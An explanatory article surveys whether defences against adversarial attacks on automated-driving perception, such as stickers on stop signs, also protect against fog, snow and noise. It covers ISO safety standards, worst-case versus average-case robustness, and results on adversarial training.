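# Can IT security and functional safety be treated as one problem in automated driving?

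## Functional safety, IT security and the claim that they are one problem

In automated driving, a vehicle's own systems steer, brake and accelerate in place of a person. Automation is usually graded using the standard SAE J3016, which runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (the system drives in all situations). At level 3, the person in the driving seat must take over when the system prompts them. At level 4, nobody has to take over as long as the car stays in the situations its makers designed it for. A car at these levels has to recognise what is on the road without human help. It does this largely with neural networks, which learn to recognise objects from many example images, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote.

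Suppose an automated car approaches a stop sign. Wet snow may be hiding half of the letters, or somebody may have put a sticker on the sign. In either case, the camera delivers an image unlike the signs in the training data, and the neural network may mistake the sign for a different one or miss it. Does the car need one defence against both snow and stickers, or a separate defence against each?

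The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS treated IT security and functional safety as a single problem in *What happens when AI gets confused* (2021). It lists dirt, overhanging branches, stickers and graffiti together, and warns that a car that misreads an obscured stop sign might speed up instead of braking. This approach rests on what can be called the equivalence claim, that defences against deliberate manipulation of perception also protect against natural disruptions such as snow, fog, glare or a dirty lens, so engineers can handle security and safety together.

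Deliberate tampering and natural conditions can also affect the same sign. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) tested a deliberately altered stop sign in severe sun glare and, in another run, in severe fog and low light. In the glare, the perception system did not read the sign reliably or consistently, and small changes in the sun's height had large effects. An attacker who alters a sign can therefore also wait for conditions that make it harder to read.

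### From the sensor to the brakes

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, describe the standard design of an automated vehicle as a chain of sensing, perception, planning and control. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data. In the perception stage, neural networks turn these data into a list of detected objects, or into a map that assigns every pixel to a category such as road, car or pedestrian. The planning stage uses that output to predict what will happen next and choose a manoeuvre, which the control stage carries out with the steering, brakes and accelerator. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) notes in *Automated driving as an AI application area* that some systems merge data from several sensors before processing while others process each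 source separately, and that a network's output can also act directly on the steering and brakes.

Planning normally works only from the output of perception. If the perception network reports a speed limit of 100 where there is a stop sign, the planning stage receives a well-formed message with the wrong content. *RACF* (2026), which proposes a way to correct distance measurements in autonomous cars, likewise starts from the observation that patches on signs and bad visibility both cause perception errors, which can spread to planning and control.

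Natural disruptions affect the start of this chain. Snow changes the object itself, fog and low sun change the light on its way to the camera, and a dirty or ageing lens changes what the sensor records. An attacker can interfere at the same points, for example by placing a sticker where snow might cover the object. BSI also describes attackers who project a traffic sign onto a building wall, where a camera detects it as it would a metal sign.

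But attackers have other ways to interfere with the system. BSI lists radio connections and storage media among the sources of input data, and attackers can tamper with the training data long before the car is on the road. Pavlitska and colleagues add timing attacks, which use flickering lights to slow the network down or delay the passing of its results to the planning stage. The claim that safety and security are one problem is most plausible for camera input, where snow and stickers both reach the network as altered pixels.

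Real-world conditions can also hinder an attacker. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) observe in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* that most published attacks happen entirely inside a computer, and that moving them onto a real road takes far more effort because nobody can foresee every viewing angle, temperature and bit of dirt on the sensor. Dirt that may blind the car may also make the attack fail. Several research groups have nonetheless made physical attacks work by optimising them to survive such changes.

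### Three disciplines and one German word

Functional safety has a narrow meaning in the car industry. The standard ISO 26262 defines it as the absence of unreasonable risk due to malfunctioning electrical and electronic components, as Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) report in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*. The definition covers a broken camera or a chip that returns corrupted values, but not fog, because every component may still be working as designed. Mohseni and colleagues count this among the limits of ISO 26262, which does not cover hazards that arise because a component cannot interpret its surroundings.

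A second standard, ISO 21448, covers these under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), four engineers at Bosch, explain the standard's model of cause and effect in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*. A triggering condition, such as a kind of road sign missing from the training data, exposes a functional insufficiency, here the network's inability to deal with unfamiliar signs. The result is an output insufficiency (the network names the wrong sign), which may lead to hazardous behaviour. But if the network confuses the new sign with another that also requires a stop, the car still stops and no harm follows.

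The distinction matters in practice even without an attacker. Under ISO 26262, engineers can rate a component QM ("quality management"), which means it needs no special safety measures. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) argues, with examples from driver assistance, that AI components with this rating can still contribute to SOTIF hazards.

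IT security, or cybersecurity, protects a system against deliberate interference, and ISO/SAE 21434 is its engineering standard for road vehicles. Berghoff and colleagues, who work at BSI, set out its three classic goals: confidentiality (no unauthorised access to data), availability (the service works when needed) and integrity (data are complete, correct and free of tampering). Integrity matters most when a car reads a stop sign. Attackers there usually use an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered so that the neural network gives a wrong output. BSI's consumer page *Artificial Intelligence* describes the best-known case, a 2018 test in which US researchers stuck a note on a stop sign and an AI system read it as a speed limit.

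| Discipline | Standard for road vehicles | What goes wrong | At the stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional safety (strict sense) | ISO 26262 (2018) | An electrical or electronic part malfunctions | The camera fails |
| Safety of the intended functionality | ISO 21448 (2022) | Nothing is broken, but the function is not good enough for the situation | Snow hides the letters |
| IT security | ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Someone interferes on purpose | Someone chooses a sticker to mislead the network |

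Pavlitska and colleagues note that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions neural networks. The newer ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI in road vehicles and directly addresses neural networks' lack of robustness.

Weather and dirt therefore belong to SOTIF. Anyone who says that protection against attacks also gives "functional safety" in snow is using the term loosely, for the protection of people in general. BSI itself uses it this way in *Mit Sicherheit* (2023), an issue of its magazine. Three BSI experts write there that functional safety has the highest priority in mobility, and they explain it as the protection of health and environment. They also call cybersecurity an essential foundation of road safety. This means that a car cannot be safe unless it is secure, which falls well short of saying that safety and security are the same.

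Safety and security are easy to conflate in German because *Sicherheit* means both. German engineers often use the English words to keep them apart, but still mix them up. In the same issue, an interviewer asks Vasilios Danos, a cybersecurity consultant at the testing company TÜVIT, how far his work already takes "AI-Security" into account. Danos answers that the *Sicherheit* of AI applications is already an essential aspect of modern vehicles, and he gives ISO 26262, which is about malfunctions, as an example of a standard that new vehicles must meet.

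### Three readings of the claim

The claim that functional safety and IT security are one problem has no obvious single author. Engineers and institutions come close to making it, but they do not all mean the same thing. Some mean that attacks and weather can trigger the same weakness, some that the same defence works against both, and some that the same evidence can show that a car is protected against both. Someone can accept the first of these claims and reject the others.

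Pavlitska and colleagues state most plainly that the weakness is the same: "the same sensitivity to small perturbations causes safety-critical failures and enables adversarial manipulation". Abrecht and colleagues call this sensitivity brittleness, meaning that a change that leaves the meaning of a scene intact can still greatly change the network's output, whether the change comes from illumination, weather, sensor noise or a targeted attack. *RESBev* (2026), a paper on making a car's bird's-eye view of its surroundings more robust, likewise groups attacks, snow, fog and failed cameras together as "perception anomalies".

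Berghoff and colleagues attribute the shared weakness to the huge number of possible inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values of eight bits each, consists of 1,204,224 bits, so there are 2 to the power of 1,204,224 different such images. Photographs of real traffic signs make up a tiny fraction of them. Training covers almost nothing outside that fraction, so the boundaries the network learns between "stop" and "speed limit" can only be approximate. The safety risk is that a harmless input that differs enough from the training images may fall on the wrong side of a boundary.

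Berghoff and colleagues find it "much more worrying" that an attacker can compute such inputs efficiently. They say that adversarial examples rarely occur by chance, but that in a realistic network one can almost always find some close to an ordinary image. This limits the first reading without refuting it. Snow and a sticker can push an image across the same badly drawn decision boundaries, but snow does so only by accident, and many of the inputs an attacker could find may be ones that no weather would produce. A network can therefore perform well in snow and still be easy to fool.

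Pavlitska and colleagues looked at five limitations of neural networks and found that their seriousness differs between safety and security. When a network accepts physically absurd scenes, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air, they rate the safety impact as relatively low and the security risk as higher, because an attacker can create such scenes on purpose. They acknowledge that these ratings rest on their own judgement, and no accident data support them.

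The best argument for a common defence is that some defences work by detecting the effect of a disturbance, whatever its cause. Fraunhofer IKS gives the example of a car on a motorway that detects a stop sign just after passing a sign with a limit of 120. The stop sign is implausible, and the car should not brake for it. Cross-checking against other sensors and a map would expose this error whether it came from a trick of the light, a prankster or a projector. Abrecht and colleagues similarly expect sensor fusion, the combining of several sensors, to help with both adversarial examples and detections that flicker from one video frame to the next.

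The closest thing to a German slogan for this view appears in *Widerstandsfähige KI* ("Resilient AI"), a brochure from the German standards body DIN on its specification DIN SPEC 92001-2. In it, Stephan Hinze, managing director of the company neurocat and initiator of the specification, promises that it will help organisations make their AI software more resistant to "alle erdenklichen Störprozesse" (all conceivable kinds of disturbance). The rest of the brochure is more careful. It distinguishes robustness against mathematically optimised disturbances, which serve an attack, from robustness against naturally occurring ones, and calls for both, so a single specification can contain separate defences for each.

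There are reasons to expect that attacks and natural disturbances need two sets of defences. Berghoff and colleagues reported in 2020 that no general defence could reliably withstand an adaptive attacker, one who knows how the defence works and plans around it. A filter that removes snow from images may therefore work well against snow but barely hinder such an attacker. For safety and security to be one problem, defences against attacks would also have to work against weather, and that is not guaranteed either. Abrecht and colleagues mention that adversarial training, in which developers train a network on deliberately manipulated images, can reduce its robustness to some natural disturbances. They also warn that very different triggering conditions can lead to the same wrong output and call for different remedies. A sticker and a snowfall may therefore have to be handled differently even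 if both cause a car to miss a stop sign.

The third reading concerns proof. Its best argument starts from the fact that nobody can inspect a large neural network and deduce how it will behave. The BSI's *Mit Sicherheit* says that such systems are hard to verify formally and that testers have to rely on experiments. If developers must photograph, simulate and drive past altered signs anyway, they might as well test snow and stickers on signs in one campaign and write one report. DIN SPEC 92001-2 similarly takes both kinds of robustness through one process, with 53 technical requirements. The process starts with an analysis of threats and their impact, then evaluates robustness empirically and ends with specific countermeasures.

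Safety and security differ in what a passed test allows one to conclude. To estimate how a car will cope with weather, engineers collect samples from its operational design domain (the roads, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to work) and measure how often it errs. Abrecht and colleagues stress how hard it is to make such samples representative, but there is at least a distribution of conditions for them to represent. An attacker deliberately picks the rare case in which the car fails, instead of meeting it by chance. Even an error rate of one in a million means that there is a failure for him to look for. The established procedures reflect this difference. The safety analysis under ISO 26262 rates how often people will be exposed to a situation, while the security analysis under ISO/SAE 21434 rates how feasible an attack is.

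Evidence about natural conditions becomes outdated too. Electric scooters appeared on the roads after many training sets were complete, and Abrecht and colleagues expect a network to classify scooter riders as pedestrians. ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to keep monitoring their vehicles in the field for reasons like this. Scooters spread regardless of whether they confuse cars, but an attacker who learns that a certain kind of sticker fools a certain model has an incentive to use more of those stickers.

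### Whether an attack is a safety matter

Specialists disagree about whether adversarial examples belong to safety or security. Mohseni and colleagues classify perturbations by intent. They treat natural perturbations such as snow, rain, lens faults and electromagnetic interference as safety hazards, and adversarial perturbations as security hazards because someone exploits a vulnerability to cause harm. Their review therefore deals mainly with natural disturbances, with a short discussion of attacks at the end. Nikhil Kapoor is more tentative in his chapter of *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of methods for AI safety. He writes that robustness against attacks "might be more of a security issue than a safety issue", while robustness against weather and noise is "highly safety-relevant". He then uses the single term "robust training" for methods that improve either.

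Abrecht and colleagues treat adversarial examples as a safety problem. They first illustrate the SOTIF model with a network that misses a stop sign because of an adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed to mislead it. The patch is the triggering condition, where another author might have used fog, and brittleness is the source of the insufficiency.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Mohseni and colleagues ask who or what caused the disturbance, Abrecht and colleagues ask what in the network failed, and both questions can be answered for the same event. Abrecht and colleagues also say explicitly that they are mapping problems and leaving solutions for later, since solutions depend on the particular system. Their paper is good support for the claim that safety and security problems share a weakness, but they take no position on whether one defence would be enough. Sorting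 by intent doesn't rule out common tools either. Mohseni and colleagues recommend estimating a network's uncertainty to catch ordinary errors, and they cite work that uses the same technique to detect attacks.

Intent is also hard to use as a criterion when the hazard is a sticker. In 2023 the Deutsches Museum in Bonn opened an exhibit, developed with BSI, where visitors cover part of a traffic sign and watch on a monitor how an AI system classifies it. A sticker with the words "Eating Animals" is enough to make the system classify a stop sign as a priority sign, which gives the driver the right of way. On a real street, whoever put up that sticker did so deliberately, as a slogan for people to read, and probably never thought about cars. Under the definition of Mohseni and colleagues, it would be a safety hazard, but the same sticker would be a security hazard if someone who knew its effect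 had put it there, even though the camera would record identical pixels. The two cases differ in how the sticker came to be on that sign. Someone spreading a slogan puts it wherever they happen to walk past, whereas an attacker can build a substitute for the car's network, as Berghoff and colleagues describe, test different designs on it, and put up only the one that works.

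## When protection against the worst case includes the ordinary case

A car that withstands every attack also withstands snow if an attacker could cause every change that snow causes, because none of those changes can then be worse than the worst attack. Most defences against attacks, however, assume a far narrower range of changes than bad weather causes.

### Worst case and average case

The argument needs a perturbation set, which Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, describe informally as the set S(x) of all images that should count as equivalent to an image x. For a photograph of a stop sign, S(x) might contain every version in which each pixel is slightly lighter or darker. Let f be the classifier and y the right answer, here "stop". There are then two ways to ask for robustness:

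Worst case: f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x).

Average case: f(x′) = y with probability at least 1 − p, if chance picks x′ from S(x) according to a distribution D.

Here p is the error rate that engineers are willing to accept, and D describes how often each change occurs.

If the worst-case condition holds, S(x) contains no image that f gets wrong, so the error rate is zero for every possible D. The guarantee doesn't depend on who or what changed the image. It covers changes caused by a vandal, a scratched lens or a faulty cable, provided that the resulting image lies in S(x).

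The reverse does not hold. If f gets one of a million equally likely images in S(x) wrong, it satisfies most average-case requirements but fails the worst-case condition.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, prove the corresponding result for collections of images. The share of images classified correctly under every change in the set is never higher than the average probability of a correct answer under random changes from it. They also show that the two figures are equal when D is the most harmful of all possible distributions, because that distribution puts all its weight on a single bad change for each image, as an attacker does. Since engineers rarely know the true D, Wang and colleagues propose measuring robustness under the worst distribution in a limited family. The result lies between the worst-case figure and the average for any one distribution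 in that family.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *PRBench* that protection against attacks generally also brings protection against random changes, but "not vice versa". They compared training methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. A network trained with random noise recognised 99.12% of images on average when random noise changed each pixel by up to 0.03 (about 8/255) on a scale from 0 to 1, but its accuracy fell to about zero under the strongest attacks. A network trained adversarially with projected gradient descent (PGD), a step-by-step search for the most harmful change, scored 99.63% in random noise and 46.34% under the strongest attacks.

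The adversarially trained network was less accurate on unaltered images than the network trained with noise, at 83.83% against 94.17%. The percentages for random noise don't reflect this difference, because they leave out images that a network gets wrong even without noise. Multiplying them by the accuracies on unaltered images gives roughly 84% correct answers in random noise after adversarial training and 93% after noise training. Someone who worried only about random noise would therefore choose the noise-trained network, which attackers can fool almost every time.

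The formal argument also applies image by image. It covers at most the 46% of images that withstood the attacks, because a stronger attack might have succeeded on some of those. Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool, but it doesn't prove that the worst-case condition holds.

### Fog and the usual attack budget

The argument covers fog only if foggy images lie in S(x). Research on adversarial examples mostly defines S(x) by a budget, a limit on how much each pixel may change. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, give 8/255 as the standard value in their field. This allows each colour value to change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

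Researchers usually simulate fog with a simple optical model:

x′ = tx + (1 − t)A

In this formula, x is the brightness of a pixel in clear air, from 0 for black to 1 for white, t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, and A is the brightness of the fog. If t = 0.7 and A = 0.9, a dark pixel with x = 0.1 becomes 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34. This is a change of 0.24, or about 61/255, more than seven times the budget. The budget applies to every pixel separately, so one such pixel puts the foggy image outside S(x), and a network with a perfect guarantee for 8/255 may still fail in this fog.

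This is not an extreme case. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, calculate t as e^(−βd), where d is the distance to the object, β is the density of the fog, and visibility is about 3/β. If visibility is 200 metres, t = 0.7 corresponds to a sign about 24 metres away. For the dark pixel to stay within 8/255, t would have to be at least 0.96, which means the sign would be less than 3 metres from the camera.

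Raising the budget to 61/255 doesn't solve the problem. If one image shows a stop sign, another shows a speed limit, and their pixels differ by no more than 122/255, the image halfway between them lies in both perturbation sets. The network would have to classify it as both signs. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, object that a budget large enough to include a night-time image also includes images that no camera could produce. They conclude that engineers learn nothing about real disturbances from a bound over such a set. A successful proof would, however, cover the night-time image too. But a useful network will hardly ever pass, and engineers can't tell from a failed proof whether the network would go wrong at night or only on one of the impossible images.

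### Building the set around the weather

The implication holds again if engineers define S(x) by the properties of fog. For example, S(x) could include every image of the form tx + (1 − t)A with t between 0.5 and 1 and A between 0.8 and 1. This set contains the fog calculated above, with t = 0.7 and A = 0.9, so a network that is correct throughout the set is correct in this fog, whether the fog is natural or comes from a smoke machine. To allow for objects at different distances, engineers can replace t with e^(−βd) for each pixel and let β vary instead. There are still only two unknowns, A and β, although the whole image changes.

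This guarantee covers all fog the model can express, and only that fog. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) points out that the standard model assumes the same atmospheric light everywhere, which is generally realistic only by day. Headlights that light up fog at night break this assumption, and patchy fog breaks the assumption of a single density. The guarantee also no longer covers stickers, because no values of t and A can reproduce a sticker on a sign.

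Even a realistic-looking fog model can be the wrong one for a particular network. Ghalan and colleagues tested small networks that steer a simulated car directly from camera images, and they first tried the standard formula. It reproduced the simulator's fog fairly well, but the networks reacted to it far more strongly than to the fog it was meant to stand for. They therefore took pairs of images from identical camera positions, one clear and one in the simulator's fog, and defined S as all the blends between them:

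x(s) = x_clear + s(x_fog − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1

Blends only approximate thinner fog, because real thin fog still hides objects that are far enough away, whereas a blend keeps a trace of them at every s below 1. But the formula has only one unknown, which makes a proof feasible. The software passes a range of s through the network's layers and calculates limits that the steering command cannot exceed. These limits may be too wide but never too narrow, so if they lie within the safe range, the network is safe for every blend. To keep the limits tight, Ghalan and colleagues divided the range of s into 16 pieces and calculated limits for each separately.

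On a simulated urban road, a network trained only in clear conditions had a steering error of 0.69 times the tolerance in full-strength fog, but 1.01 times the tolerance at an intermediate strength of s = 0.41. In low sun, the error was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times at s = 0.60. The network would have passed a check at full strength alone in both conditions. The car left its lane on every lap in fog and in low sun, but those laps used the full-strength conditions, so they don't confirm that the intermediate strengths cause failures. Ghalan and colleagues leave that test to future work.

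Their results also show that a worst-case requirement can reject a car that would cope with all the fog it ever meets. A network trained in fog, darkness and low sun as well as clear conditions kept its lane on every lap in fog and at night, yet it failed the proof for both. The proof for fog allowed the fog's strength to change from one camera position to the next, at 133 positions along the road, and the network would exceed the tolerance if every change pushed the steering in the same direction. Natural fog is very unlikely to follow such a pattern, but the worst-case requirement includes it, as though an attacker controlled the fog.

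Other researchers have built sets from different physical effects. *veriFIRE* (2026), a case study on detecting wildfires, starts from a sensor manufacturer's four-parameter formula for blur. A small network imitates the formula and feeds its output to the detector, so a proof can cover both together. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) deals with camera movements in front of flat objects such as traffic signs. It describes existing guarantees as covering only a narrow subset of the changes that can occur when a camera forms an image.

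Snow and changing light are harder to put into a formula. Wong and Kolter train a generative network on pairs of images of the same scene, one with a disturbance and one without. Varying the network's internal settings within a limited range then produces variants of any new image, and these variants form S(x). *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) applies formal proof to such sets. They can also be used for training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) trained classifiers on the most difficult variants that a learned model could find and tested them on traffic signs in snow. Their accuracy dropped by 20 to 25% from moderate to heavy snow, compared with nearly 40% for ordinary classifiers.

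A learned set is only useful if it includes real snow. Wong and Kolter require that, for every real disturbed image, S(x) contains an image within a small distance of it. That makes the set a reasonable model of the disturbance but doesn't quite restore the guarantee, because the network may be correct on the generated image and wrong on the real one beside it. Adversarial examples rely on such small differences. Engineers can restore the guarantee by extending the proof to a small region around each generated image, but this makes the proof more difficult.

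The same method can cover weather and attacks in one proof. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026) illustrates this with an image of a red light that a system compresses, transmits and reconstructs. The image may be blurred to any degree, and both adversarial noise and ordinary transmission noise may alter the signal within fixed limits. The researchers put these natural and deliberate disturbances into the same set, so one proof shows that the classifier still recognizes the light as red under every combination.

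Separate proofs for fog and stickers would not be enough, because a network may correctly classify clean signs in any fog and signs with any sticker in clear air, yet fail when a sticker and fog occur together. The set therefore has to contain t(x + δ) + (1 − t)A, where δ is the sticker's change to the image. Fog weakens the sticker's effect by the factor t, but it also weakens the contrast between the letters and their background by the same factor.

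### Random noise and the nearest error

In the argument so far, protection against attacks also covers natural disturbances, but only those inside the set. However, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that protection against small attacks can also reduce errors from random noise many times larger than those attacks.

Their theory starts with a linear classifier, where a flat boundary separates the images it gets right from those it gets wrong. Let d be the distance from an unaltered image to this boundary. Noise adds an independent random number to every colour value in the image, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight towards the boundary can cause an error. That part also has standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The error rate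 μ is therefore the probability that a normally distributed number with standard deviation σ exceeds d, so

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, and the boundary lies 2.33σ away.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so the length of the noise vector is typically σ times the square root of that number, or about 388σ. Almost all of the noise is in directions that don't affect the classification. An attacker who moves the image straight towards the boundary needs a change of 2.33σ, about 0.6% of the random noise's typical length. For the smaller CIFAR-10 images, Ford and colleagues calculate that a 1% error rate in noise of length 5.54 implies an error at a distance of 0.23 from the original image.

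The formula also shows why protection against attacks helps more against noise than the other way round. If a defence against attacks doubles the distance to the boundary, from 2.33σ to 4.65σ, the error rate in noise falls from 1% to about two in a million. If engineers set out to reduce errors in noise and achieve the same reduction, they only double the length of the change an attacker needs, to about 1.2% of the length of the noise. Attacks and noise both cause errors by moving inputs across the same boundary, but protection that is ample against noise may hardly hinder an attacker.

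Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues measured how well the formula fits them. For several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they compared the noise level that caused 1% errors with the distance to the nearest error that a PGD search could find. Most images came close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. For one picture of a panda, 0.1% of noisy versions were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. Another attack, which could aim for any wrong category, succeeded at 0.024. The linear prediction therefore gives a good idea of the scale of these distances, but it can't serve as a safety margin for an individual image.

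One part of the theory doesn't depend on linearity and holds for any classifier. According to the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if noise causes errors at a rate μ below one half, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For an error rate of 1%, that distance is 2.33σ. But this is the distance from the noisy images, not the clean one. In principle, a network could make no errors near a clean image and all of its errors farther out.

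Protection against worst-case changes can fail to cover random noise, as Ford and colleagues found with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. An adversarially trained network had apparently learned to turn grey pixels pure black or white, which cancels small changes. In strong random noise, it recognised only 78.2% of the digits, while an ordinary network recognised 96.9%. The defence suited the simple black-and-white images and the size of changes allowed in training, but did not carry over to larger disturbances.

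Noise training can be similarly narrow. Kireev and colleagues trained a network with noise at σ = 0.05 and found that its average loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are, was lowest near that level and rose when the noise was either stronger or weaker. They explain that in high dimensions, nearly all noise vectors of a given σ have almost the same length, so training on them does not guarantee low loss on shorter ones. Leaving half of the training images free of noise largely fixed the problem.

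Random noise is mostly harmless because its many independent parts rarely line up in the direction of the boundary. Fog, by contrast, shifts all dark pixels towards the same grey, and a large share of this coordinated change may point towards the boundary. Neither the linear formula nor the isoperimetric inequality limits that share. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced accuracy in severe simulated fog, even though it helped against noise.

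Later theory makes the link between attacks and random changes more precise, but does not remove this restriction. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) derive a lower limit on the probability that a classifier withstands random changes. In simplified terms, the probability of an error is at most the average loss under those changes, divided by the smallest loss that a wrong answer can have. They show that improving this limit leads to a form of adversarial training that gives less weight to the most extreme examples. However, their random changes follow a normal distribution around the original image. To obtain such a limit for fog, engineers would need a distribution of realistic foggy images instead.

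## Adversarial training tested on fog, snow, blur and noise

A proof of robustness against small attacks doesn't cover fog. Researchers have tested whether adversarial training helps there since 2019, mostly on photographs with simulated weather, and have consistently found that it makes networks worse at recognising things in fog. It can help with random noise, but researchers disagree about whether it helps against natural disturbances on average.

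### How adversarial training works

In ordinary training, software shows a network many labelled images and adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its answers, to reduce the loss. Adversarial training adds a search before each adjustment. Suppose an image shows a stop sign and the budget is 8/255. For every colour value, the software calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value would increase the loss, and moves the value a small step in that direction. If a value has moved by more than 8/255, the software sets it back to that limit. It repeats this process on the altered image, perhaps ten times. The software then adjusts the weights so that the network answers "stop" for the altered image too. The new weights have new weak points, so the software starts a new search for every batch of images.

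Kireev and colleagues give the usual formula for this procedure:

min_θ E [ max_δ L(x + δ, y; θ) ], where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the weights, x for the image, y for the right answer, δ for the change, ε for the budget and L for the loss. The inner maximum is the search for the most harmful change. E is the average over all training images, and the outer minimum is the adjustment of the weights. Each step of the search follows the rule

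δ ← Π(δ + α · sign(∇L))

where the gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss grows, α is the size of the step, and Π cuts the change back to the budget.

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value, and is usually limited to 8/255. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. An attacker limited by the ℓ2 norm can change a few pixels a lot or the whole image slightly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74.

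Kireev and colleagues report that even a one-step search doubles the computation. One step can also be too few when the budget is large, because the network may learn to withstand a one-step search but still fail against a longer one.

A more serious drawback is lower accuracy on unaltered images. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) compares two networks of the same design (ResNet-50) on ImageNet. The ordinary network classified 75.2% of unaltered images correctly, and the adversarially trained one 60.5%. When an attack could change each colour value by up to 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 18.1% and the adversarially trained network's to 58.5%.

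Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2024), in *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training*, attribute part of this loss to overwriting what the network has already learned. They trained a network normally, then retrained only some of its layers on attacks. Retraining only the early layers lowered accuracy on both attacked and unaltered images, whereas retraining later layers did less damage. Their method therefore selects which weights to update, and they report a better balance between the two kinds of accuracy than with earlier methods. They also report that, after a certain point, more adversarial training makes a network less robust to attacks on images it has not seen before, a problem that ordinary training doesn't have to the same degree.

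### Fifteen kinds of simulated damage

The standard test for natural disturbances comes from Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, who published it in 2019. They took the test images of well-known collections and damaged them with 15 "common corruptions", each at five levels of severity. The corruptions fall into four categories:

- noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse noise)
- blur (defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur)
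- weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness)
- digital changes (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression)

CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Other researchers have since applied the same corruptions to Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. A network's overall score is usually its average accuracy across all corruptions and severities. Kireev and colleagues point out that the benchmark is meant to test networks on corruptions they weren't trained on, so developers should keep these 15 out of the training data.

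Scores on this benchmark can depend on details unrelated to the weather. Ford and colleagues' network classified 57% of images correctly in the most severe Gaussian noise when they added the noise themselves. Its accuracy was only 10% on the published files with the same noise, because those files had also gone through JPEG compression, which makes a difference people can hardly see.

The average also gives all 15 corruptions equal weight. Three of them are kinds of noise and only one is fog. A network's score can therefore rise because it handles noisy and pixelated images better, even if it has become much worse in fog, which may be acceptable in photo-sorting software but not in a car.

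### Conflicting averages

Ford and colleagues (2019) tested a publicly available network that its developers had trained adversarially on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Its average accuracy under corruptions was 80.9%, compared with 76.3% for an ordinary network. The gain was largest for glass blur, from 51.1% to 80.2%, and was also large for shot noise, from 59.3% to 82.8%. However, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 72.7% in fog, from 76.6% to 44.2% in the densest fog, and from 92.2% to 77.0% when the images had less contrast.

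Despite the losses in fog, Ford and colleagues saw a practical use for testing attacks and corruptions together. They examined several published defences that other researchers had shown to be ineffective against attacks, and none improved accuracy in random noise either. Testing a new defence in noise is much easier than searching for the strongest attack, and a defence that doesn't help there deserves suspicion. This supports, to a limited extent, the idea that safety and security can share evidence, because a natural test can expose a bad defence against attacks even though it can't show that a defence is good.

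Ford and colleagues could not study adversarial training on ImageNet because they found no suitable network. A year later, Rusak and colleagues had such networks and found the opposite effect. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 averaged 29.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C, ten percentage points less than an ordinary one. A larger network, ResNet-152, also lost ten points. Its accuracy fell from 42.8% to 9.3% at reduced contrast and from 49.1% to 4.6% in fog, but improved slightly in snow, from 38.7% to 42.0%, and on pixelated images.

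In 2021, Kireev and colleagues offered an explanation for the conflicting averages. Earlier researchers had used existing adversarially trained networks without adjusting the budget to the new purpose. Kireev and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with many budgets. At the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, average accuracy on corrupted images was 73.8%, slightly worse than the 74.6% of an ordinary network. At 1/255, it was 82.7%. They explain that a large budget reduces accuracy on unaltered images so much that accuracy on corrupted images falls too.

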